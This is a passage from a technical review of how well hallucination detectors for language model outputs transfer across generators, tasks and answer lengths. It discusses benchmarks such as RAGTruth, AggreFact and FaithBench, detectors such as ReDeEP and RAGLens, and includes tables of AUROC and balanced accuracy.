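where h(t) is the activation vector of token t and τ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the tokens get further apart in the text. They used these values as weights for averaging the activations into one vector per answer. The share of common neighbours rose to between 17% and 30%, and a detector trained on the new vectors reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 on another model. This is well above guessing but about the same as perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generator found its own answer, which needs no training and reached about 0.63. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary, reached about 0.75. Deng and colleagues report that their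 full system, which learns the weights and also compares tokens across layers, beats the other detectors in their comparison on unseen models. Even so, a user with access only to finished text has a simpler option in the probes of Obeso and colleagues, because the model that produces the activations never changes.

Several other experiments have found that changing the generator has little effect on detector performance. In *HalluPeer*, having two other models write the injected errors changed the F1 for deciding whether a review contained one by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's text still performed well on text from Claude-3.5-Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, though it was weaker on Gemini-2.0-Flash.

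Transfer to a new generator should be easy, partly because developers train models of the same period on similar text with similar methods, so the models tend to make similar mistakes. In RAGTruth, three of the six generators are versions of Llama-2. Holding out the 70B version leaves the 7B and 13B versions in the training data, which may be why it was the easiest of the six to transfer to. The generators also receive the same prompts, and annotators apply the same rule to all of them, so a new generator changes the writing style and the mix of errors but little else.

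The mix of errors can still matter a lot. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models each factual question three times and sorted the wrong answers into two groups. In one group, the model repeated the same mistake. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football. In the other group, the mistake changed between attempts. When asked who composed "The Mission", a model answered "various", then James Horner, then The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone.

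Three of the models repeated the same answer in 59% to 77% of their errors, depending on the question set. The fourth, Dream, did so in only 16% to 30%. Dream is a diffusion model, which starts from a masked answer and fills in words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Models also made different kinds of mistakes on the same question. Of the 347 questions that both Dream and LLaDA, another diffusion model, got wrong, LLaDA repeated its answer while Dream's varied on 181, and the reverse happened on 17.

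A detector that looks for disagreement between sampled answers scored 0.80 to 0.96 on mistakes that varied across samples, but only 0.34 to 0.55 on mistakes that were repeated. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used agreement to define the two groups. When they measured variation between whole answers in two other ways, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

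A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its scores on repeated and varying mistakes, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector scores 0.50 on repeated mistakes and 0.90 on varying ones. If 70% of a generator's mistakes are repeated, the overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.62. If only 25% of another generator's mistakes are repeated, it is 0.80. The overall AUROC differs by 0.18 even though the detector's score on each kind of mistake is the same for both generators. Darshan and colleagues studied signals from repeated sampling, so their figures don't apply to classifiers that read a text and its source. But the same calculation holds for any detector that finds some kinds of error more easily than others. This may help explain why the 16 detectors compared in *OpenHalDet* (2026) did better on some generators than on others.

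RAGTruth contains no later generators, so it cannot show how a detector would do on them. The held-out results do offer a hint, since GPT-4, the strongest of the six generators, was also the hardest to transfer to. Itkin attributes this to GPT-4's lower hallucination rate and different pattern of errors. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so the lower rate alone cannot be the cause, and the explanation must lie in GPT-4's text.

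In the five-model experiment, all the probes of Obeso and colleagues did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model states true facts that the probe's smaller model never learned, so the probe cannot tell them from fabrications. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, although they also had more trainable weights. One of the two designs in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) also did worse as the models got larger. Its F1 fell from 0.64 on the model used for development to an average of 0.51 across all the models tested, while the other design held steady, at 0.60 and 0.63.

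### From older summarizers to newer ones

A direct test needs human labels for generators of different ages. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine collections of labelled CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact, and divides the generators into three groups. The oldest includes the pointer-generator network, which predates the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The middle group has early Transformers such as BERTSum and GPT-2. The newest has BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which researchers had trained further on summarization.

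The table shows the balanced accuracy of five detectors, in per cent. DAE is the link-by-link detector of Goyal and Durrett, trained on human-labelled XSum summaries. Its scores for the older XSum groups are missing because its training data included summaries from them. The two versions of SummaC apply an entailment model to pairs of sentences, one from the article and one from the summary. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and check whether the article and the summary give the same answers.

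| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail, oldest | middle | newest | XSum, oldest | middle | newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the five detectors averaged 74.1% on the oldest summaries and 63.7% on the newest. QAFactEval scored highest on the oldest summaries and dropped the most, by almost 19 points, while QuestEval scored lowest on them and barely dropped. The average for four ways of prompting ChatGPT as a judge fell further than the detectors' average, from 70.8% to 54.9%.

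The researchers chose a separate threshold for each detector, dataset and group of generators, using validation examples from the same group, so thresholds tuned on other generators cannot explain this loss. They had far fewer validation examples for the newest group than for the oldest (459 against 2,297), so its thresholds were probably less accurate. In a second analysis of the newest summaries, they chose one threshold per detector for the whole group. SummaC-Conv fell to 61.0%, QAFactEval rose to 67.8% and QuestEval rose to 70.2%, each with a margin of error of three to four points. The five detectors averaged 65.7%, still a loss of about 8 points, but their ranking on newer summaries is unreliable.

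Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to newer summarizers making fewer obvious mistakes. Older summarizers often made errors that a detector can easily notice, such as repeating themselves. BART and its contemporaries rarely did, so the errors that remained were subtler. The researchers did not measure how obvious the errors were, but their data show that a change in the types of error explains little of the loss. QAFactEval caught 79% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries whose only error was an invented noun phrase, and 56% of those whose only error was a noun phrase that garbled something in the article, so a shift from inventing to garbling would have lowered its accuracy. But inventions declined only slightly, from a little over half of all errors to about half. Even a shift of ten percentage points would have lowered the share of errors that QAFactEval catches by only about two points.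 Most of the loss must therefore come from errors that fall into the same categories as before but are harder to spot.

This pattern does not appear on XSum. QAFactEval did better on the newest summaries than on the oldest, and SummaC-Conv did about the same on both. About 70% of errors were inventions in all three groups, which is not surprising when the reference summaries contain facts that the articles lack. Several detectors were also already close to chance on the oldest XSum summaries, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

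The grouping has two other weaknesses. Different annotators labelled different generators, so a change in labelling can look like a change in the errors. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two collections had labelled in opposite ways, and corrected the labels by hand. Newer summaries may also be harder to judge, and because none of the detectors was trained on the newest ones from CNN/Daily Mail, the benchmark cannot show how much of the loss such training would recover.

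Combined scores had hidden the loss because about 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries in AggreFact come from the oldest generators. A detector could therefore move up a leaderboard by getting better at finding errors that current systems no longer made. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Goyal, Li and Durrett, which found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of the models in AggreFact's newest group, and that existing detectors could not reliably find the errors in GPT-3's summaries.

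### Summaries by large language models

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains human labels for summaries by ten more recent generators, including GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-70B. The summarized passages came from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which measures how often language models hallucinate when they summarize. Most passages were about 100 to 400 words long, and some were written to trick a model, for example by mixing facts about two people in the same profession.

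Annotators sorted each suspicious phrase into one of three groups. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports. A "benign" one is missing from the passage but true or reasonable, and a "questionable" one is open to disagreement. A summary counted as hallucinated if its worst phrase was unwanted or questionable. Twelve detectors scored between 44.9% and 57.7% balanced accuracy, and the best was GPT-4-Turbo with a prompt. MiniCheck, which was trained on errors written by GPT-4, scored 50.5% to 55.0% depending on the version.

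Bao and colleagues did not choose these summaries at random, so the figures can make detection on modern text look harder than it is. They first ran five detectors on the leaderboard's summaries: TrueTeacher, True-NLI, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They then favoured passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, reasoning that annotators' time was better spent on hard cases. After they removed unsuitable passages, 66 remained, with ten summaries each.

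This selection limits how well those five detectors can do. When they split three to two on a summary, at most three are right, so their average accuracy on it cannot exceed 60%. With a four-to-one split, it cannot exceed 80%. Better detectors would not raise the limit, because the researchers would have picked the summaries on which those detectors disagreed. The five averaged 51.5% balanced accuracy on FaithBench. The seven that were not used in the selection averaged only slightly more, 53.7%, probably because detectors trained on similar data fail on similar summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of generators and detectors may not hold for ordinary summaries.

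People also find the hard cases in FaithBench difficult to label. The 11 annotators first worked alone, and their agreement beyond chance was close to zero in some batches. After they discussed their differences, their agreement on which cases were unwanted hallucinations, rather than consistent or benign, rose to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the detectors' mistakes on FaithBench are therefore probably on cases that the annotators could have labelled either way.

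### Separating the selection from the age of the generators

Running the same detectors on summaries that were not chosen for their difficulty shows how much the selection matters. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with four datasets. AggreFact's newest group contains summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS. RAGTruth's news summaries come from its six generators of 2023, and TofuEval has meeting summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models of that period. The fourth dataset is a later version of FaithBench with 75 passages, from which the researchers left out the benign and questionable cases. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with each detector judging the whole summary at once.

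| Detector | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

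The first four detectors lost much of their accuracy when the text came from large language models. HHEM-1.0-Open scored 25 points lower on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, and TrueTeacher scored 16 points lower. On TofuEval, all four were within eight points of guessing. Nobody selected the RAGTruth or TofuEval summaries for their difficulty, so these results are better evidence than FaithBench's that a detector can do well on BART's errors and poorly on those of later generators.

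Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) and GPT-4o did about as well on output from the language models of 2023 as on output from BART. FaithBench was the only benchmark where their accuracy fell by about 20 points. For these stronger detectors, most of that loss probably comes from how the benchmark's passages were selected. GPT-4o also helped select the passages, using the same prompt it was tested with, which lowers its score further. But o3-mini, a reasoning model that had no part in the selection, reached at most 68.8% with any of the three prompts that Tamber and colleagues tried.

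The first two columns differ in summary length as well as the age of the generator, since language models tend to write longer summaries than BART did. A single false claim may barely change a detector's score for a long text. Tamber and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.3-70B break each summary into separate claims for the detector to check. On RAGTruth, HHEM-1.0-Open rose from 53.4% to 66.2% and AlignScore-large from 52.8% to 67.9%. On AggreFact, their scores changed by only a few points. Splitting the summaries therefore removed about half or more of the loss for these two detectors. But it lowered TrueTeacher's score on RAGTruth to 56.5% and Bespoke-MiniCheck's to 73.3%.

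Thresholds may explain another part of the loss, but the researchers don't report AUROC, which would show whether they do. The subject matter also changes, from news to meetings. The results are therefore consistent with a real loss on later generators, but they don't show how large that loss is.

### Using labels from one generator to judge another

An automatic judge can detect many of the errors in FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which gives a prompted language model the passage, the summary to be judged and up to nine summaries of the same passage by other generators. Human labels on those other summaries mark which phrases are hallucinated and whether they are unwanted, benign or questionable. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with an unwanted hallucination and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203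 consistent ones.

The labelled summaries probably help because different generators often make the same mistake about a passage. If annotators have already marked a confusion between two people in one summary, the judge only has to recognize it in another. As the number of labelled examples in the prompt grew, the judge caught more of the hallucinated summaries and raised only slightly more false alarms. The nine examples also show the judge what the annotators count as a hallucination, which should help with passages where careful people disagree.

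The gain depends on having labels for the same passage, so FaithJudge cannot check a summary of a new document. It is useful for comparing a new generator with older ones on a fixed set of passages. In a ranking of FaithBench's ten generators by how many of their summaries contained any kind of hallucination, FaithJudge ordered six pairs differently from the human ranking, while Vectara's earlier leaderboard, which uses HHEM, ordered 16 differently. But FaithJudge missed many of the errors made by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, so it makes generators with many hallucinations look somewhat better than they are.

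### Generators released in 2025 and 2026

Few published tests appear to use text from generators released in 2025 or 2026. Deng and colleagues studied eight models, including Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Qwen3.5 from those years, on question answering, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. But they tested whether a classifier can be transferred from one model's activations to another's, not whether newer models' errors are harder for a text classifier to detect.

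Tamber and colleagues have also used FaithJudge to rank 30 generators, including o3-mini, released in January 2025. The ranking shows how often the judge flags each generator, but they measured the judge's accuracy only on the human-labelled responses in FaithBench and RAGTruth, whose newest generators date from 2024. If a newer model gets a passage wrong in a way that none of the labelled generators did, the judge has no example of that mistake and may miss it, so the ranking could understate the model's hallucination rate.

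## From one task to another

A new task changes more about a text than a new generator does. In RAGTruth's data-to-text task, the generator describes a restaurant from a record in JSON, a format that stores data in named fields, while the sources for the other two tasks are prose. The hallucination rate also differs between tasks. Among the test responses that Llama-2-7B wrote, 82% of the restaurant descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with about a third of the answers and summaries. A detector that only recognizes restaurant descriptions can therefore do well on the three tasks together. But it can't identify which restaurant descriptions contain hallucinations, and it may fail altogether on a new task.

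### A good score without finding errors

Dubanowska and colleagues found this problem when they checked ReDeEP, a detector that Sun and colleagues published in 2025. ReDeEP measures two things inside the generator. The first is how strongly the attention heads that copy words from earlier text attend to the source while the generator writes. The second is how much the feed-forward layers change the generator's internal state, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that it was drawing on knowledge from its training instead of the source. Weak attention to the source and large changes to the internal state both raise the hallucination score. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its users tune several settings on labelled data.

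Sun and colleagues reported ReDeEP's results for all three RAGTruth tasks together. Dubanowska and colleagues also computed the AUROC within each task for three generators, including Llama-3-8B, which is not one of RAGTruth's original six.

| Generator | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarization | All tasks together | Rule: flag all data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
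| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71–0.73 |

For every generator, ReDeEP scored higher on the three tasks combined than on any single task. On Llama-2-7B's restaurant descriptions it did worse than guessing, tending to give sound descriptions higher hallucination scores than faulty ones.

The last column belongs to a rule that the researchers wrote for comparison. It flags every data-to-text response and nothing else, without looking at what the response claims. For Llama-2-7B, the test set has 150 responses per task, of which 123 are hallucinated in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarization. That makes 226 hallucinated and 224 sound responses. The rule catches the 123 data-to-text hallucinations, or 54.4% of the 226, and misses the other 103. It wrongly flags the 27 sound data-to-text responses and passes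 the remaining 197, or 87.9% of the 224. Because the rule gives only two scores, it leaves many pairs of responses tied, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. The result is the average of the two percentages:

(123/226 + 197/224) / 2 = (0.544 + 0.879) / 2 = 0.712.

ReDeEP's two versions scored 0.733 and 0.746. Two trained probes also scored about the same as the rule. SAPLMA, a small neural network that learns to tell true statements from false ones, scored 0.704, and a probe that estimates semantic entropy from activations scored 0.714. The rule's verdicts correlated more closely with the labels (0.45) than ReDeEP's scores did (0.40 to 0.42).

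An overall AUROC can hide a weak detector because most of the pairs used to calculate it mix tasks. The 226 hallucinated and 224 sound responses form 50,624 pairs, but only 13,466 of them, or 27%, contain two responses from the same task. The rest compare, for example, a faulty restaurant description with a sound news summary, and a detector gets most of those right if it scores restaurant descriptions higher. Assuming that ReDeEP gave each response the same score in both calculations, it ordered about 80% of the mixed pairs correctly but only 55% of the pairs within a task. The rule orders 79% of the mixed pairs correctly, counting ties as half, and 50% of the pairs within a task. About 70% of ReDeEP's small advantage over the rule therefore came from pairs within a task.

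A detector that uses activations can easily pick up the task. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations at the last token, and it identified the JSON-based task perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that ReDeEP or any other detector uses it. ReDeEP may not have learned anything about tasks, since it would get the same benefit if the generator attended less strongly to a JSON record than to an article, whether or not its output contained a mistake.

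To find the actual errors, a detector has to compare the details of the description with the data. In one RAGTruth record, the Wi-Fi field for a restaurant called Apna Indian Kitchen contains "no", but Llama-2-7B wrote that the restaurant has free Wi-Fi. The record's JSON format is the same whether the description gets the field right or wrong, so a detector that responds to the format cannot distinguish a correct description from an incorrect one.

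The same pattern appears in detectors that learn from labels and in those that work from text alone. A logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B's activations scored 0.80 on the three tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. The entailment model MiniCheck scored 0.663 overall in tests by Rathmayr and colleagues but only 0.490 to 0.605 within each task. Niu and colleagues reported results for each task when they introduced RAGTruth, and Dubanowska and colleagues do not blame the dataset. They recommend comparing any new detector with simple rules based on the training data and with a plain linear probe. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on sentences containing a negation, which suggests that it had partly learned whether a sentence was negated instead of whether it was true.

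### Failures on other tasks and datasets

If detectors rely on the task, they should do badly when the task changes. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this by training detectors on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and running them on all three. The detectors included logistic regressions, random forests, SAPLMA and a classifier trained on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The table gives the AUROC they reported for Llama-2-7B.

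| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | Random forest | SAE classifier | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Question answering | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | Data-to-text | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Question answering | Summarization | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Data-to-text | Data-to-text | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Data-to-text | Question answering | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
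| Data-to-text | Summarization | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Summarization | Summarization | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Summarization | Question answering | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Summarization | Data-to-text | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The detectors' scores on a new task average 0.52, barely better than guessing. But their scores on the task they were trained on average only 0.57, so most of them were weak even before the task changed. The experiment also used the layer and settings that had worked best on all three tasks combined, which may have favoured layers that separate the tasks well over layers that reveal errors.

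They also moved detectors between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a dataset of short questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model answered the questions, and Llama-3-70B labeled the answers by comparing them with the reference answers. On SQuAD, logistic regressions scored 0.69 when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. The random forest fell from 0.66 to 0.50 and the SAE classifier from 0.67 to 0.48, while SAPLMA scored 0.55 on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth. Training only on RAGTruth's question answering, the task most like SQuAD, did not help, and every method scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Detectors trained on SQuAD did no better on RAGTruth, scoring between 0.45 and 0.50 on its three tasks together. The results for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5 Mini were similar.

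ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.52 on SQuAD whether the researchers tuned it on RAGTruth or on SQuAD itself, so the change of dataset did not cause the failure. The signals it relies on did not work on Llama-2-7B's SQuAD answers.

Tuning mattered more on Dolly, another collection of human-labeled responses written from a supplied context. ReDeEP scored 0.62 on Llama-3-8B's Dolly responses with settings tuned on Dolly, and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the settings tuned on Dolly lowered its score only from 0.75 to 0.72. Dolly lacks RAGTruth's large group of restaurant descriptions, which can keep the score up when the settings are wrong. The rule that flags all data-to-text responses scores 0.71 to 0.73 for Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, so ReDeEP's 0.72 may not reflect any ability to detect errors.

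Some of the 0.50 AUROCs in these experiments probably also reflect badly placed thresholds. The SAE classifier trained and tested on question answering caught 41 of 52 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 36 of 98 sound answers. Its hit rate (41/52) and its pass rate on sound answers (62/98) average 0.711, exactly the reported AUROC. The researchers therefore seem to have computed this AUROC from the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts instead of its graded scores, which makes it a balanced accuracy. In most of its tests on other tasks, the SAE classifier flagged every response, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 however well its scores rank the responses. The results for the logistic regressions and random forests show signs of the same calculation.

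SAPLMA's figures do reflect ranking. For example, after training on question answering, it flagged every data-to-text response but still had an AUROC of 0.59. Its average on a new task was 0.55, and it reached 0.65 when trained on summarization and tested on data-to-text. Those figures are poor, but they show a weak signal that sometimes carries over to a new task, while the SAE classifier's figures show none.

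### Evidence that some ability carries over

Two other studies used stronger detectors and found that part of their ability survives a change of task. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built RAGLens, which also uses SAE features. A language model processes the source and the response, and the SAE turns the activations at each response token into features. For each feature, RAGLens keeps its highest value anywhere in the response, then selects the features that carry the most information about the label. Calling the selected values z₁ to zₖ, it estimates the probability p of a hallucination from

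log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + … + fₖ(zₖ),

where β₀ is a constant and each function f is a curve fitted to one feature. Because the contributions simply add up, one can see what each feature does. One feature that raises the score responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age.

Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on one RAGTruth task and tested it on the others. The table shows its AUROC using activations from Llama-2-7B.

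| Trained on | Tested on summarization | Tested on question answering | Tested on data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Question answering | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Data-to-text | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

A detector trained on summarization lost little when moved to question answering, scoring 0.83 against 0.88 for one trained on question answering. The reverse move lowered the score by 0.11. Moving to or from data-to-text lowered it by between 0.18 and 0.28, and a detector trained on data-to-text was close to guessing on summaries. The pattern was the same with Llama-2-13B. Xiong and colleagues also compared the detectors with the models themselves, prompted to reason about faithfulness step by step, but the prompted models were easy to beat because they scored about 0.5.

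Data-to-text probably differs from the other two tasks because its source is a set of fields. Answers and summaries both restate prose, so features that respond to an unsupported phrase can work for both. In a test of different layers, the detectors for answers and summaries worked best with activations from the middle of the model, while those for data-to-text worked about equally well at every depth. This is consistent with the detectors using different signals for the two kinds of source, but doesn't prove it.

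RAGLens did better on new datasets after training on all of RAGTruth. It reached 0.80 on AggreFact and 0.76 on TofuEval, only 0.02 to 0.03 below detectors trained on those datasets. Detectors trained on AggreFact scored 0.53 on RAGTruth and 0.61 on TofuEval. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to RAGTruth's mixture of tasks, since AggreFact and TofuEval each contain a single task. But a detector trained on TofuEval reached 0.77 on RAGTruth, so variety of tasks can't be the whole explanation. TofuEval's summaries come from large language models, as RAGTruth's responses do, whereas AggreFact's come from older summarizers. The kind of generator may matter as much as the number of tasks.

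Rathmayr and colleagues tested probes trained on all three RAGTruth tasks. With the largest of their four observer models, the probe's AUROC was 0.880 on data-to-text, 0.858 on question answering and 0.838 on summarization, so it clearly found errors within each task. These average 0.859, only slightly below the 0.894 for all tasks together. Judging by the hallucination rates, a rule that flags every data-to-text response would score about 0.72 on the same 2,700 responses, so recognizing the task cannot explain much of the probe's success. Response length was another possible shortcut, since length alone scored 0.664 overall. But when the researchers compared responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

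On HaluEval, which the probes had not seen in training, the results varied by task:

| HaluEval task | AUROC across four observers |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.84–0.94 |
| Dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| Summarization | 0.64–0.70 |

Rathmayr and colleagues suggest that dialogue is hard for the probes because RAGTruth contains none. That doesn't explain why the probes did worst on summarization, which RAGTruth does contain. Training on summaries did not guarantee good scores on other summaries, as was also true of the detectors that went from XSum to CNN/Daily Mail. For three of the four observers, the probes did better on HaluEval's question answering than on RAGTruth's, probably because HaluEval's planted errors are easier to detect. Each wrong answer usually contradicts the passage in one short statement. The researchers compare the probes' HaluEval scores only with their RAGTruth scores,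 not with the scores of probes trained on HaluEval, so it is unclear how much of the loss on dialogue and summaries comes from harder test data.

They also trained probes on a different task, question answering with no source text, where the label depended on how closely the answer's words matched a reference. On RAGTruth these probes reached between 0.64 and 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on RAGTruth itself, even though three of the four observers had 428,619 question-answering examples and RAGTruth supplies only 15,090. Part of the gap arose because the question-answering probes used all the activation coordinates and lower numerical precision. Against RAGTruth probes that also used all the coordinates, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.21, so the additional examples still did not make up for the difference in task.

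### Why the studies disagree

Dubanowska and colleagues concluded that detection outside the training distribution is "currently out of reach", but added that new methods might change this. RAGLens and the observer probes are evidence against the general claim. The studies differ in several ways, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is partly inference.

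The clearest difference is how well the detectors worked on the tasks they were trained on. The probes that Dubanowska and colleagues trained averaged 0.57, whereas RAGLens reached 0.82 to 0.88. This is probably partly because of where the probes took their activations. Dubanowska and colleagues used the last token for their logistic regressions, and it may carry only a faint trace of a mistake made early in the response. Rathmayr and colleagues compared averaging over the whole response with using a single token, and averaging scored at least 0.07 AUROC higher at every layer they tried. RAGLens also covers the whole response.

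Overfitting probably weakened those probes further. Judging by their test counts, Dubanowska and colleagues seem to have trained on the responses of one generator at a time. RAGTruth's training split has about 2,500 responses per generator, or roughly 840 per task, which is fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama-2-7B activation vector. With six times as many responses, Rathmayr and colleagues still found that a probe on all the coordinates memorized its training data unless they limited its capacity. A probe that has memorized 840 restaurant descriptions is unlikely to recognize errors in news summaries.

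RAGLens's transfer may look better than it is because the experiment mixed responses from several generators. RAGLens scored 0.84 on RAGTruth when Xiong and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B's own responses and 0.88 in the transfer experiment, which suggests that the transfer experiment included responses from all six generators. Those generators hallucinate at very different rates, and all of them wrote responses for all three tasks. A detector that learned to recognize an error-prone generator's style from summaries could therefore use it on answers too, unlike the shortcut in the single-generator experiments, which doesn't work on a new task. Separate results for each generator would show whether this matters, but Xiong and colleagues give only the combined figures. Recognizing generators cannot be the main cause of the observer probes' success, since their average over single generators,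 0.857, is close to their overall 0.894.

The studies also computed AUROC differently. Where Dubanowska and colleagues computed it from yes-or-no verdicts, a threshold that no longer fitted would have pushed the result towards 0.50. For RAGLens and the observer probes, AUROC measured the ranking directly.

These differences make the results compatible. The task shortcut is real, and the rule that scores 0.71 is a good reason to distrust any RAGTruth result reported only for all tasks combined. But the near-random transfer comes from probes that were already weak on their own task. Stronger detectors keep much of their performance when moved between answers and summaries but lose a good deal of it when the source changes from prose to records. On HaluEval, their results vary in ways that nobody predicted.

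### Short and long answers

Output length can also change with the task. Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, without adapters, trained on either short or long answers produced without any source text. The short answers came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and each contained one detail to judge, such as a name or date. The long answers came from prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible, so true and false details appeared together. The researchers repeated the training with different amounts of data.

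Probes transferred much better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. On short answers, probes trained only on long ones came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. This is unfortunate for anyone building a detector, because short answers are much easier to label. A program can compare a trivia answer with a reference, but every detail in a long answer needs a separate search.

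The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the training data, since the probes had the same design in both cases. A likely reason is that long answers contain more kinds of details in more varied settings, including some that resemble trivia answers. A probe trained on trivia learns only from details that directly answer a question, not from cases like the fourth date in a paragraph about a court case, where the surrounding sentences may be correct.

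Long answers are also harder for methods that need no training. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on short answers and 0.72 on long ones, and perplexity fell from 0.90 to 0.76. A detector tested only on short answers may therefore seem far better than it will be on paragraphs. The 0.10 that the probes lost is in addition to the effect of length, because it is the difference between two probes tested on the same long answers.

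Obeso and colleagues also tested their main probes, trained on a mixture of long and short factual answers, on a task with no names or dates to check: telling correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The version with adapters scored 0.88 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, ahead of semantic entropy at 0.85 and 0.79. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes pick up a broader signal of whether the model is right. But solution length may have raised the probes' scores, because each solution was scored by its highest-scoring token and a long solution has more chances to contain a high score. If models also make more mistakes on problems that need long solutions, some wrong solutions would score higher because of their length alone. Comparing solutions of similar length, as Rathmayr and colleagues did for RAGTruth, would show how much length matters.

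### Whether the best detector stays the best

Someone choosing a detector for a new task may have only published rankings on other tasks to go by. *OpenHalDet* gives an idea of how reliable those rankings are by comparing 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one procedure. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers split each dataset into training, validation and test portions, and fitted the trained detectors separately for each dataset. The benchmark therefore shows whether a method that works well on one task also works well on another after new training, but it does not measure transfer.

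The table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each type of task and each generator. MIND, PRISM and SAPLMA are small neural networks trained on activations, and SEP is a simpler probe. The others need no training and either compare several sampled answers (the two SelfCheck versions, SAR, LN-Entropy and EigenScore) or ask the generator whether its answer is right (self-evaluation).

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
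|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM 0.82 | MIND 0.78 | SAPLMA 0.81 | MIND 0.78 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | PRISM 0.80 | SAPLMA 0.70 | MIND 0.79 | MIND 0.84 |
| Summarization | PRISM 0.68 | SelfCheck-NLI 0.70 | MIND 0.67 | PRISM 0.67 |
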